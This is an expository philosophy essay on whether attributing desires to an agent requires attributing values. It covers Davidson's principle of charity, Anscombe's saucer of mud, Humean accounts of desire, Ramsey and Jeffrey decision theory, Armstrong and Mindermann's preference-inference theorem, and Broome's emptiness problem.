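# Whether attributing desires to an agent requires attributing values to it

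## The question and its terms

To attribute a desire to someone is to say what they want. Philosophers disagree about what this requires. The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) held that we can't work out what another person wants without also attributing values to them, mostly values we share. His opponents think wanting is simpler than that, and that a person can want something without seeing any point in it.

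A woman walks past a bakery, stops a few steps on, turns back and buys a loaf of bread while a neighbour watches from across the street. She may have been hungry, she may have wanted a present for the brother she is about to visit, or she may have wanted to please the baker, whom she likes and who has had a slow morning. Each of these desires fits everything the neighbour saw. More watching would help up to a point. If she tears off the end of the loaf and eats it on the pavement, the present looks less likely, but she might also do that to please the baker if he could see her through the window. She may also have had more than one of these desires. Lepore and Ludwig (2004) point out in *Donald Davidson* that people often have several sets of reasons for doing something and act on only one of them, so she could have been hungry and still have turned back purely for the baker's sake.

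Stranger desires would also fit what she did. Perhaps she wanted the number of loaves on the shelf to be odd, or wanted to stay dry and believed that bread in a bag keeps off the rain. Such explanations are unlimited, because a desire explains an action only together with a belief, and we can make any desire fit if we can assign her whatever belief we like. The neighbour chooses only among food, family and friendliness, which are things that a person could care about. The dispute is over what entitles him to limit his choice to these.

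### The terms

A desire is an attitude of wanting something to be the case, whatever its source or strength. Thirst, a whim and a lifelong ambition all count. This is wider than everyday usage and close to the technical usage in PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, where a desire is any state that motivates. Philosophers often explain the idea by "direction of fit", meaning that a belief is supposed to match the world, while a desire is supposed to get the world to match it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), philosophers still dispute whether craving gin, preferring mangoes to peaches and having world conquest as one's goal are fundamentally the same kind of mental state.

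A preference is a comparative desire, which means wanting one thing rather than another. Davidson took preference to be more basic than simple desire because it is more closely tied to choice. When the woman pays, she shows that she would rather have the loaf than the coins, but she shows less directly how much she wants bread apart from that comparison.

An agent's values are what it counts as important or worthwhile, not merely what it is moved to pursue. A smoker who is trying to stop may crave a cigarette and count smoking it as worth nothing. The distinction is necessary because if "wanting" simply meant "valuing", the definition would settle the question without argument. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, keeps the two apart. He discusses an account that identifies desire by its role, alongside belief, in producing action, and he leaves open how desire relates to the values that people find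 in what they do. Davidson was less strict. He used "evaluative attitudes" to cover both plain wanting and holding something to be right, so showing that a person has evaluative attitudes in his sense does not yet show that she has values.

An interpreter is anyone who works out what an agent believes, wants and means from what the agent does and says. Examples include the neighbour, an anthropologist in an unfamiliar village and a father with a two-year-old. This report leaves open whether animals or computers are agents.

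The principle of charity is the rule that an interpreter must find an agent largely coherent and largely right by the interpreter's own lights. The neighbour assumes that the woman can see that the shop is a bakery and knows that money buys bread. Without such assumptions, he could not rule out the theory about the rain. These assumptions concern her beliefs, but in 1970 Davidson described interpreters as looking for a theory on which other people are consistent, believe truths and are also lovers of the good, "all by our own lights" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)*). Most of the controversy is about the part concerning the good.

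### Finding out, making true and being good

Three questions about the woman's desire are easy to confuse: how anyone can find out what she wants, what makes it true that she wants it, and whether what she wants is good.

To find out, the neighbour can watch her or ask her. If she says the loaf is for her brother, her answer is good evidence, though she could be lying or wrong about herself.

What makes it true depends on what her wanting consists in, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several rival theories. According to the most widely held one, she wants her brother to have the bread if she is disposed to do whatever she believes is likely to bring that about. Some philosophers say instead that she must be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to her that he has it, and others that his having it must appear good to her. Timothy Schroeder identifies desires with a mechanism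 of unconscious learning from reward, which would make her wanting a fact about what drives that learning. All these philosophers could send the neighbour to look for the same evidence, but they disagree about what it is evidence of.

Now suppose that, without her knowing, her brother has coeliac disease and the bread will make him ill. She wants to give it to him and considers giving it worthwhile, but it is still a bad present. What an agent values is a fact about the agent, separate from any fact there may be about whether the thing deserves to be valued.

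The step from how we find out what someone desires to what makes it true that she desires it causes the most trouble. A doctor uses a thermometer to find out whether a patient has a fever, but the fever does not consist in the thermometer reading. Similarly, the neighbour may have to assume that the woman has sensible values before he can tell what she wants, but this might be a fact only about his method. Ellis raises this difficulty for Davidson's account of belief in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, asking why we should learn what a belief is from the steps an interpreter would have to take. Ellis finds very little in Davidson's writings that answers this directly.

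Interpretationism would close the gap, because it holds that an agent has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of the agent assigns. Ellis distinguishes a weaker and a stronger reading of it, again for belief. On the weaker reading, a person believes something if and only if an interpreter could interpret her as believing it. The same kind of match could hold between fevers and the readings of a perfect thermometer. On the stronger reading, which philosophers call constitutive, believing something is nothing more than being interpretable in that way. Davidson accepted a consequence of the stronger reading, that when two interpretations account equally well for everything a person does, no hidden fact decides between them. For desire, this means that if hunger and the present were still tied after all possible evidence was in, there would be no fact about which of them the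 woman really wanted to satisfy.

### Five claims

The thesis that desires require values can mean at least five things.

- *The coherence claim.* An agent with desires must largely meet the formal norms of logic and consistent choice. A shopper who took rye over white, white over a bun and the bun over rye, and whose other choices mostly ran in circles too, would have no preferences for anyone to report.
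- *The worth claim.* An interpreter must credit an agent with seeing something worthwhile in most of what it wants. If the woman wants the loaf, she presumably sees something in having it, such as a full stomach or a pleased brother.
- *The sharing claim.* The interpreter must find many of the agent's basic values among her own. The neighbour can recognise a present only because he, too, thinks that pleasing a brother is worth some trouble.
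- *The correctness claim.* The basic values of any agent that someone can interpret must be mostly correct. If health, company and her brother's happiness are among the woman's basic values, then most of the things on that list really are worth having.
- *The moral claim.* Those values must include moral ones, such as fairness or concern for others. Nobody could interpret the woman as wanting bread, or anything else, if it had never mattered to her in the least whether she cheated people.

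Several of these claims appear together in Davidson's writings, but accepting one does not commit anyone to the next. Suppose a man collects used bus tickets, ranks them by serial number and never contradicts himself in a trade. His choices are coherent, but he may see no value in the tickets. An atheist can understand that a monk sees holiness in his fast without valuing holiness herself. Two duellists can both believe that an insult requires bloodshed, and both be wrong; Davidson himself denied that agreement about values makes them true. A hermit who lives for music and mathematics may value only things that deserve to be valued, none of them moral.

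These are single cases, and most of the claims are about the bulk of an agent's desires or values, so the cases refute none of them. They do show where a stronger claim would need another premise.

The inference also fails in the other direction. Two people may both have correct values and share very few of them, because there are many things worth caring about. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Anscombe made a related point with the Latin phrase *bonum est multiplex*, "good is of many kinds". She thought that a person who wants something must be able to say what is desirable about it, but that no particular answer compels anyone to want it.

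### Where the question came from

The debate has two sources, and the better known one began with language. In *Word and Object* (1960), Davidson's teacher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language using only what its speakers do and what happens around them. He called this radical translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* gives the famous example. A rabbit runs by, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Lo, a rabbit". She tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in front of other rabbits, and the speaker assents. But he would assent just as readily if the words meant "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part", since wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. Quine concluded that better evidence could not settle which translation is correct, because there is no fact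 about which one is.

Lepore and Ludwig report that Quine brought the manuscript to Stanford in the 1958–59 academic year and went through it with Davidson, who later said that it changed his life. Davidson turned radical translation into what he called radical interpretation by bringing in belief. A speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what she means by it and partly because of what she believes, so an interpreter who knows neither has one piece of evidence and two unknowns. As Ellis describes it, Davidson's solution was to hold belief fixed and solve for meaning. The interpreter assumes that most of the speaker's central beliefs agree with the interpreter's own, and works out the meanings from there.

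Davidson had met the same difficulty before, in a form that involved desire. Choices depend both on how much a person wants the possible outcomes and on how likely she thinks they are. At Stanford in the 1950s, he found a technique for separating the two without assuming either, then learned that the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already found it in 1926. Davidson also tested decision theory in experiments with Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel. For years his writing on interpretation dealt mainly with belief and meaning. When he added desire as a third unknown, he applied the principle of charity to it too, and concluded that interpreter and agent must share their leading values.

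Anscombe started from action, and her argument does not need an unknown language or an outside interpreter. She defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. If someone asks a woman why she turned back, she might say that she is going to buy bread, and if asked what for, that she will take it to her brother. The questions can go on until she says what is desirable about the thing, for instance that he will enjoy it, and at that point "What for?" no longer has a use. Anscombe called such an answer a desirability-characterisation, and she held that some things a person can describe are not things a person can want. Her reasons for writing *Intention* were partly moral. Wiseman traces them to the ethical and political quarrels that occupied her between 1956 and 1958, including her public opposition to Oxford's honorary degree for Harry Truman.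 Davidson called *Intention* the most important treatment of action since Aristotle, but his argument and hers rest on different premises, and an objection to charity does not affect her point about reasons.

### The view that anything can be wanted

The main opposing view goes back to David Hume. In "Of the influencing motives of the will", a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act and can never oppose a passion. On his view, a passion is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief about what exists or leads us to choose means that will not work. It is therefore not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...", or to want what one admits is one's lesser good more ardently than one's greater. The last case bears most closely on values, because the strength of the person's desire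 does not match his own estimate of what is worth having.

Later Humeans went further than Hume in holding that desires can have any object at all, though philosophers now often credit him with this view. Hume's own claim was about what reason can condemn, and he thought that what people in fact want is fairly ordinary. He derived most attraction and aversion from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and added some instincts, such as kindness to children and the love of life. The later view fits the theory that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about, since that theory sets no limit on what can be desired. The view is also distinct from the Humean theory of motivation, on which action always requires a desire. A person could accept the theory of motivation and still agree with Anscombe about what can be desired.

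A Humean would agree that the neighbour outside the bakery is right to ignore the idea that the woman wanted an odd number of loaves on the shelf, because hardly anybody wants such things. Davidson, like the Humean, could allow that she has one such desire if her other desires were ordinary. They disagree about a woman whose desires are all like that, where neither she nor anyone else could see any value in what she wants. The Humean would call her very strange, and hard to predict until somebody spotted the pattern, while Davidson would deny that she wants anything.

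## What choices and consistency settle about preferences

A Humean can point to decision theory, the well-developed mathematical study of rational choice, which seems to let us find out what people want without asking what is worth wanting. It sets no limits on what anyone may prefer and requires only that a person's preferences fit together. When they do, we can calculate from them how strongly she wants each thing and how likely she thinks it is. If an interpreter needed nothing more, the neighbour outside the bakery could work out what the woman wants without crediting her with any values, and he would have to accept only the coherence claim.

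### From choices to beliefs

A climber in Davidson's *Problems of Rationality* (2004) wants to see into the next valley and can climb one of two mountains. K1 is easier but may not give him a view, while he is certain to get one from K2, the harder climb. The best outcome for him is climbing K1 and getting the view, and the worst is climbing K1 and getting none. Climbing K2 falls in between.

Davidson supposes that the three outcomes are evenly spaced but gives no figures. Let their utilities, which are numbers for how strongly the climber wants each outcome compared with the others, be 1 for K1 with the view, 0.5 for K2 and 0 for K1 without the view. If he thinks the probability of a view from K1 is p, then climbing K1 is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p to him. He will therefore choose K1 if he thinks a view more likely than not, and K2 if he thinks it less likely. Anyone who knows his utilities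 and sees him start up K1 can infer that he believes a view is at least as likely as not.

Now suppose he rather enjoys a hard climb, so K2 is worth 0.8 to him. He will start up K1 only if he puts the chance of a view above 0.8. An onlooker sees the same choice as before, but this time the climber must be much more confident of a view. If the onlooker knows neither the utilities nor the beliefs, he learns only that the climber's confidence in the view is greater than the value the climber sets on K2.

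Frank Ramsey's method for separating the two starts with an event that the climber does not care about in itself, such as a coin toss. Suppose he can choose between two bets. One gives him the best outcome on heads and the worst on tails, and the other swaps them. If he has no preference between the bets, he must think heads and tails equally likely, however much he cares about the view. He can then be offered a choice between K2 for certain and one of these bets. If he doesn't mind which he gets, K2 lies halfway between the best and the worst outcomes and has a utility of 0.5. If he prefers K2, its utility is higher, and further bets will narrow down its value as closely as we like. Once we have a scale of utilities, we look for an outcome that he ranks level with climbing K1 and taking his chances. If that outcome has a utility of 0.7, he thinks the probability of a view is 0.7.

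We needed only his preferences between pairs of things, not how much he wants anything or how sure he is. This is why Davidson regarded desire as in one way more basic than belief. We can work out what someone believes if we know enough about what he prefers, but we can't tell whether he wants a view just from knowing that he thinks he is 70 per cent likely to get one.

The method works only if his preferences form the right sort of pattern. They must be transitive, for instance, so that if he prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, he also prefers tea to water. Such requirements govern how preferences relate to one another and never rule out a preference by itself. A climber who hated views and always hoped for cloud could meet all of them. Davidson called the requirements normative because they partly define rationality, but he thought it no accident that people roughly meet them. This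 was because he held the coherence claim, that we can attribute beliefs and desires only to someone whose attitudes form a roughly rational pattern, and that the further a person falls short of it, the less clearly we can describe even what has gone wrong.

### From options to sentences

For Davidson's purposes, theories like Ramsey's have a "fatal drawback" because using them requires already knowing which propositions the agent is choosing between. In the calculation about the mountains, the outcomes were already specified. An onlooker sees only a man walking up a path. The man may think of himself as choosing between a route his father loved and one his father never tried, or between staying visible from the village and getting out of sight. In that case, the view isn't among his outcomes at all, and the numbers 1, 0.5 and 0 don't measure anything. Ramsey's bets are also a problem because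 the climber has to understand that the outcome depends on the coin, and we could tell that he understood this only if we could already talk to him.

To avoid relying on bets, Davidson turned to a version of decision theory by the American philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey treats everything that a person can prefer as a proposition, including the proposition that she performs some action. His formula for the desirability of a proposition is

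$$\mathrm{des}(A)=\sum_i \mathrm{prob}(S_i\mid A)\;\mathrm{des}(A \wedge S_i)$$

Here des(A) is the desirability of A, which we can think of as how welcome the news would be that A is true. S₁, S₂ and so on are the different ways things might turn out, exactly one of which will happen. prob(Sᵢ | A) is how likely the agent thinks Sᵢ is, supposing A is true, and des(A ∧ Sᵢ) is how welcome it would be for A and Sᵢ to be true together. We multiply these two numbers for each Sᵢ and add up the results. If A is "I climb K1" and the climber puts the chance of a view at 0.7, the desirability of A is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. This is the same result as before, but it doesn't require offering him a bet.

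In Jeffrey's theory, we can infer a person's beliefs from her preferences by comparing how she feels about a sentence and about its negation. A tautology, such as that it will either snow tomorrow or not, is news to no one, so we can set its desirability at zero. The desirabilities of a sentence and its negation, each multiplied by its probability, must then add up to zero. Davidson's example is a person who would be equally pleased to learn that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow and that she will find a quarter in the street. Call the desirability of each 1. If she rates a nuclear war at −999, she must think the probability of peace is 0.999, because 0.999 × 1 and 0.001 × −999 cancel out. If she rates not finding a quarter at only −0.01, she must think her chance of finding one is about one in a hundred. The figures are invented, but they show that a person can welcome two pieces of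 news equally while thinking one far more likely than the other. The measurement is a little weaker than Ramsey's, and more than one combination of probabilities and desirabilities may fit the same preferences, but Davidson thought it good enough to explain what people choose.

Jeffrey's method still requires knowing which propositions a person is ranking. Davidson proposed to start from preferences between sentences that the agent understands and the interpreter does not. If a diner abroad points to the fourth line of a menu rather than the seventh, an observer can record that the diner prefers line four without being able to read either line. Similarly, Davidson's interpreter records that a speaker would rather have one sentence true than another, and tries to work out from many such preferences what the sentences mean.

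To do Jeffrey's calculations, the interpreter has to recognise negations and tautologies, so she must find at least some logical words in a language she can't yet understand. Davidson suggested that she look for a word meaning "not both". Suppose the speaker has a word, O, that joins two sentences into one. If O means "not both", the order of the sentences makes no difference, and he will be indifferent between S O T and T O S. This isn't enough to identify O, because "and" and "or" behave in the same way.

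The rest of the test joins a sentence to itself. If O means "not both", then S O S means "not both S and S", or simply "not S", and X O (X O X) means "not both X and not X", which is a tautology. No coherent person prefers both a sentence and its negation to a tautology, because the tautology's desirability is an average of theirs. The interpreter therefore checks whether the speaker ever prefers both S and S O S to X O (X O X). If O meant "and", S O S would amount to S and the longer sentence to X, so this would happen whenever she preferred S to X. Davidson concluded that if it never happens, whichever sentences she tries, O can only mean "not both". Logicians call this connective the Sheffer stroke and can define the other connectives with it. For example, "S and T" is (S O T) O (S O T).

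The interpreter next uses patterns of inference to identify words such as "all" and "some", and then to sort the remaining words into names and predicates. To find out what these mean, she has to connect them with the world. If the speaker gives a sentence a high probability when and only when it is raining nearby, she supposes the sentence means that it is raining. She becomes more confident if he gives it a lower probability when the rain is hard to see, and a higher probability given another sentence that she has tentatively translated as "There is a patter on the roof". Once she knows what his sentences mean, she also knows what he believes and wants, because she has already recorded his attitudes to those sentences.

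Davidson wanted to show what evidence would be enough in principle to interpret a speaker. He didn't claim that anyone learns a language this way. The steps up to identifying "not both" require only that the speaker's preferences be coherent. Identifying sentences about rain also requires the principle of charity, applied to the speaker's beliefs about the weather, because another speaker could have exactly the same pattern of preferences among sentences and mean something else by every noun in them. Davidson held that the interpreter must make a comparable assumption about values, though the formal method alone doesn't establish this.

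### Three agents who do the same things

Davidson's interpreter assumes that the speaker is roughly rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a theorem about what follows without that assumption. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which programs are built to infer a person's "reward function" from what the person does. The reward function lists how good each action is for the person in each situation. Most such programs assume that people choose the best action, perhaps with some random errors. But people also make systematic errors, so Armstrong and Mindermann treated the way a person gets from rewards to actions as a second unknown, which they called the planner. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, irrationality and bias.

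They supposed that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Even then, she can't tell what the person wants. Suppose the woman from the bakery goes in whenever it is open and walks on whenever it is shut, and that this is all there is to know about her behaviour. The table shows the rewards for each action for three agents who behave this way.

| Agent | How she chooses | Open: go in | Open: walk on | Shut: try the door | Shut: walk on | What she does |
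|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Goes in if open, walks on if shut |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | Goes in if open, walks on if shut |
| Aimless | Follows a fixed rule and ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Goes in if open, walks on if shut |

A rational woman, an anti-rational woman and an aimless woman could act identically in every situation, so more observation won't tell us which is which. The first always gets what she wants, the second wants the opposite and always fails to get it, and the third wants nothing. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores the rewards and produces that behaviour. This makes the problem worse than some familiar ones in the field. Doubling all the rewards is harmless because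 a woman's ranking of her options stays the same, and if we knew that she always chose the best action, we could narrow down the rewards by observing her in enough different surroundings.

Simplicity, which scientists often use to choose between theories that fit the data, gives us little basis for choosing among the three agents in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation of the woman's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a plain description of what she does. Each agent in the table is little more than such a description plus a short instruction such as "take the highest number", so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

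A preference for simplicity also fails to separate any sensible explanation from a version with its signs reversed. The best account we could give of the woman would include her tastes, her weaknesses and the mistakes she tends to make. If we put a minus sign in front of all her rewards and another in front of her planner, the new account predicts exactly the same behaviour and is hardly any longer, but it attributes to her the opposite of every desire she has.

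Armstrong and Mindermann also argued that the sensible account is probably more complex than the absurd ones. In one experiment they cite, how much people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of a person would have to include how strongly this affects her, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offered this part of the argument as a conjecture. The rest depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible account has the code "0" and everything else has a very long code. That would be cheating, because designing the language would require already knowing which account was sensible.

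Anyone who dismisses the anti-rational woman because natural selection would get rid of creatures that always defeated their own aims has already assumed something about those aims, for example that they include staying alive. Armstrong and Mindermann considered a related proposal, to treat our biases as sensible adaptations to our ancestors' surroundings, but objected that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

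Looking inside the agent is more promising. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win his money, having worked out from the cards that he probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, having judged from his manner that he has the stronger one. If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it calculates probabilities from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. This would settle the matter only if we could be sure that a variable called "P_win" really stands for the probability of winning. The parts of a human brain aren't labelled at all, so we would have to interpret them in much the same way as we interpret the person. In ordinary life we would watch Alice on other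 evenings, especially when she knew what Bob was holding. Armstrong and Mindermann agreed that this usually works for us, because we have already assumed a great deal about what people are like.

Armstrong and Mindermann called such assumptions "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour, which no amount of observation can supply. The label can mislead in a discussion of values. Someone who assumes that people generally want to avoid pain needn't think that they are right to want this or that they see any value in it. What a person wants is also a fact, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result is about inferring one kind of fact from another, although they described it as an instance of Hume's point that we can't infer what ought to be from what is.

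On Davidson's view, the anti-rational and aimless agents are easy to exclude, because neither meets the norms of rational choice. That leaves the rational agent. Her reward is 1 for whatever she is going to do, regardless of whether it involves bread, so she can never make a mistake. If she had tried the door of a shut bakery, we would have given her a 1 for that as well. We could describe any behaviour as perfectly coherent in this way unless we limit what she can want, and coherence doesn't provide that limit.

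### Maurice's circle

John Broome found the same gap while thinking about transitivity. His *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes two kinds of Humean. An extreme Humean believes that no preference or combination of preferences is irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about individual preferences but thinks it is irrational to have certain preferences together, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone who accepts the coherence claim and none of the others is a moderate Humean, at least about what it takes to have preferences.

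In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) retells Broome's example of a man called Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences seem to go round in a circle. But Maurice says that staying at home should count as two different options. He doesn't want to look like a coward, and he would look like one if he stayed at home when he could have gone mountaineering, but not if he could have gone to Rome. When we treat these as two different outcomes, the circle disappears, and his ranking from best to worst is staying at home instead of Rome, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home instead of mountaineering.

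Dividing outcomes like this is sometimes clearly right. Mamou describes a case from the economist Amartya Sen, in which a friend offers you two pieces of fruit and keeps the one you leave. You take a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when she offers you both apples, you politely take the small one. Nobody would call you irrational, because taking the small apple and leaving her the big one is different from just having a small apple.

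Unfortunately, the trick works for everyone. We can describe each outcome partly by what the person turned down, so that Maurice's three choices involve six outcomes:

- home instead of Rome, or Rome instead of home
- Rome instead of mountaineering, or mountaineering instead of Rome
- mountaineering instead of home, or home instead of mountaineering

No outcome appears in more than one of these choices. Transitivity applies only when two comparisons share an outcome, so neither Maurice nor the shopper whose choices of bread ran in a circle could violate it, whatever they chose. Broome calls this the emptiness problem. Philosophers often divide outcomes more finely to defend decision theory against counterexamples. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* examines the same danger, that this defence will leave the theory's requirements ruling nothing out.

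Broome proposed two ways of preventing this. We could say that outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Or we could let people divide outcomes as they like, but require them to be indifferent between two outcomes when nothing about the difference makes a preference rational. Either way, Maurice would have to show that avoiding cowardice is a good enough reason to distinguish two ways of staying at home. An odd number in the date of one weekend wouldn't count as a good enough reason. But a Humean can't accept either rule, because both imply that certain preferences are irrational whatever else the person prefers. Broome concluded, in a passage Mamou quotes, that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

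His argument is about which preferences are rational, so we need another premise to apply it to the question of who has preferences. Davidson supplies one by saying that only a largely rational creature has preferences. If we can make any behaviour look rational by distinguishing outcomes finely enough, Davidson's requirement excludes nobody, and the coherence claim is empty too.

Susan Hurley had already drawn this conclusion in *Natural Reasons* (1989). Her version concerns the content of preferences, so it bears more directly on interpretation. Before we can say that someone's preferences are inconsistent, we have to say what they are preferences for, and they will always be consistent under some other description of the alternatives. Hurley argued that formal requirements can't determine which description to use. We also need substantive limits on which contents are eligible to be what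 someone prefers, and she thought these limits are evaluative. "Staying at home without being a coward" is eligible because we can understand how that could matter to someone. "Staying at home on an odd-numbered weekend" isn't, unless something explains why the number matters. David Lewis similarly thought that a good interpretation avoids attributing bizarre desires. On Hurley's view, then, values help determine what someone prefers before a Humean can call the preference rational or irrational.

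### Whether the agent can draw the lines

Several philosophers have replied that somebody must decide which differences count, but that it can be the agent. James Dreier, who writes in *Rational preference* that he finds Humeanism very attractive, would ask Maurice why he chose as he did. Maurice's preferences are rational if he cares about what he is turning down, but irrational if he hadn't noticed that they go in a circle, or had noticed and didn't care. Dreier's test is whether Maurice prefers staying at home when the alternative is Rome to going mountaineering. Maurice can never face this choice, because if mountaineering were available, staying at home would mean turning it down. But he can have an opinion about it, and if he prefers home, this supports his claim that only the cowardice put him off staying there.

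Mamou objects that Dreier's test gives wrong results. He imagines a woman, Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she chooses home over Rome. Her choices make sense, yet she may well prefer mountaineering to staying at home when she could have gone to Rome, and then she fails the test. Another woman might pass it for a reason unrelated to why her choices go in a circle. Dreier could ask about more of these impossible choices until he found the one that explains her behaviour, but to count as rational, people would then need opinions about many situations that can't arise.

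This objection seems right about Dreier's test, but it doesn't refute his main idea. Mauricette's homesickness explains her choices because she really has it, whether or not homesickness is a good reason for anything. Mamou himself defends the moderate Humean on similar grounds. Decision theorists have always assumed that a description of the options includes everything relevant to the agent, so a theory of which differences are relevant to her would give the requirement of consistency something to apply to, without having to condemn any preference as irrational.

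Philip Pettit, in work from 1991 that Mamou discusses, concluded that decision theory is not enough on its own. He thought people are moved more by the properties of their options than by the options themselves. A man may want to see a film tonight but not want to disappoint his mother, who would like his company, and going to the film would have both of these properties, since he would see it and disappoint her. To know whether two outcomes are the same for him, we need to know which properties he cares about, and Pettit thought we learn this through everyday psychology, our ordinary understanding of people. Mamou thinks Pettit didn't do enough to support this last step. But if Pettit is right, the neighbour who considered only food, family and friendliness was already doing what decision theorists need someone to do.

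These replies are a satisfactory answer to Broome for Maurice himself, because he knows what he cares about and can describe his options accordingly. An interpreter still trying to find out what he cares about can't start with that knowledge. She has more evidence than his behaviour, since she could ask him, and in Davidson's method she can use sentences about choices he will never face. But she has to understand his answers. If she lets his word for "cowardly" stand for any difference that would make his choices consistent, she will never find him inconsistent and will learn nothing about him.

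### How much this supports

The coherence claim holds, but it needs an amendment. An agent's preferences are consistent or inconsistent only relative to some list of differences that matter. Neither the agent's choices nor the rules of decision theory provide that list, so the interpreter needs assumptions about what this agent, or others of its kind, would be likely to care about.

An interpreter can attribute preferences to someone without assuming that he sees any worth in what he prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, to prefer one option to another is roughly to take it to be more desirable or choice-worthy, but the calculations work just as well if a preference is only a disposition to choose. The interpreter's assumptions needn't concern worth either, although most of the examples involve people who see some point in what they do. Maurice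 thinks cowardice shameful, and Sen's guest thinks it rude to take the big apple. But suppose the interpreter has learned that people in Maurice's family can't bear to turn down a dare, though they all think dares are stupid. She can divide his outcomes correctly without supposing that he sees anything good in accepting one. She needs a limit on what is likely to move him. Hurley's further thesis, that the limit must be evaluative, requires a separate argument that people can be moved only by things they see as worthwhile, or at least that this is normally so.

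Armstrong and Mindermann come closer to the sharing claim. They point out that people often agree about one another's desires and mistakes, and infer that human beings share normative assumptions. But this agreement is about what people tend to want and when they are being irrational. Two people could agree about that and still disagree about what is worth having, as when a teetotaller and a drinker can both tell that a third man wants a whisky.

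Of the arguments in this section, only Broome's comes close to supporting the correctness claim, because he relies on facts about which differences make a preference rational. If there are such facts, they restrict what a rational person can prefer, but they don't show that an interpreter or the person she is interpreting has to get them right. Two people who both believed that odd-numbered dates bring bad luck could distinguish outcomes on that basis and still understand each other. None of the arguments supports the moral claim, since we could replace Maurice's shame and the guest's politeness with a fear of heights and a dislike of oranges, and both arguments would work just as well.

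## Whether wanting something requires seeing worth in it

Hurley's thesis that the limits on preference are evaluative would follow easily if people could only want things they saw some good in. Philosophers call this idea "the guise of the good". In *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, Kirwin (2023) finds it in Aristotle, Aquinas and Kant, and more recently in Anscombe and Davidson. The usual version covers every desire, so a single desire for something the agent saw no good in would refute that version without refuting the worth claim.

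### The saucer of mud

In *Intention*, Anscombe imagines a man who tells someone that he wants a saucer of mud. When asked what for, he replies that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. The listener would naturally try to find out what he sees in it. Perhaps the mud is a symbol of something, or he finds it delightful, or he would like to have one thing to call his own. But if he says that philosophers have taught us that anything can be desired, and that he merely happens to want this, Anscombe thinks he is talking "fair nonsense".

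When a man tells us what he sees in the mud, we also learn more about what he wants. If it reminds him of the river at home, mud from that river would please him and potting compost wouldn't. If he just wants it, we don't know whether any mud will do, or whether he will still want it once it has dried. A Humean could reply that we might learn all this by watching him, without learning what he saw in it.

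Tenenbaum (2013), in *Guise of the Good*, objects to the grammar of the example. We want to do things, or want things to be the case, and a saucer of mud is neither an action nor a state of affairs. It can't be the object of a belief either. We can fix the example by having the man want to keep a saucer of mud on his desk. Joseph Raz's example of wanting to count blades of grass doesn't have this problem.

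Anscombe's claim was narrower than the example suggests. Gosling points out in *Desirability Characterisations* that she exempts a guest who sticks out his tongue at his hostess, or raps on a gong, because he just wanted to. That answer means he had no particular reason, and she accepts it. Her claim is about people who do have a reason, like a farmer who is going to market because any farm like his could do with a Jersey cow. Health and pleasure are other answers that usually end the questioning "What for?" "It's a good thing to have" doesn't end it, because it implies that the speaker has an answer but hasn't given it yet.

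The answer need not be morally good. In another of Anscombe's examples, a Nazi caught in a trap knows he will soon die and starts to set up a mortar near a compound full of Jewish children. He would explain that this is the best way to kill the children, and that it befits a Nazi who must die to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. We can understand from this what he sees in the act without thinking any better of him. Tenenbaum observes that a psychopath who cares nothing for morality is not a counterexample either, since he may still see some good in what he pursues. The guise of the good therefore does not support the moral claim.

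Anscombe did add a requirement that points towards the correctness claim. Bond (1981), in *On Desiring the Desirable*, quotes her as saying that the good a person has in mind "must really be one of the many forms of good", even if the thing he wants doesn't possess it. On this view, the Nazi is wrong to think that murdering children befits anybody, but right that doing what befits one is a good of some kind. It is hard to see why he must be right even about that. Suppose honour, as duellists understand it, is worthless. A duellist who says his honour requires him to fight has still told us what he sees in fighting. We have to recognise honour as something a person could take for a good, even if it isn't one.

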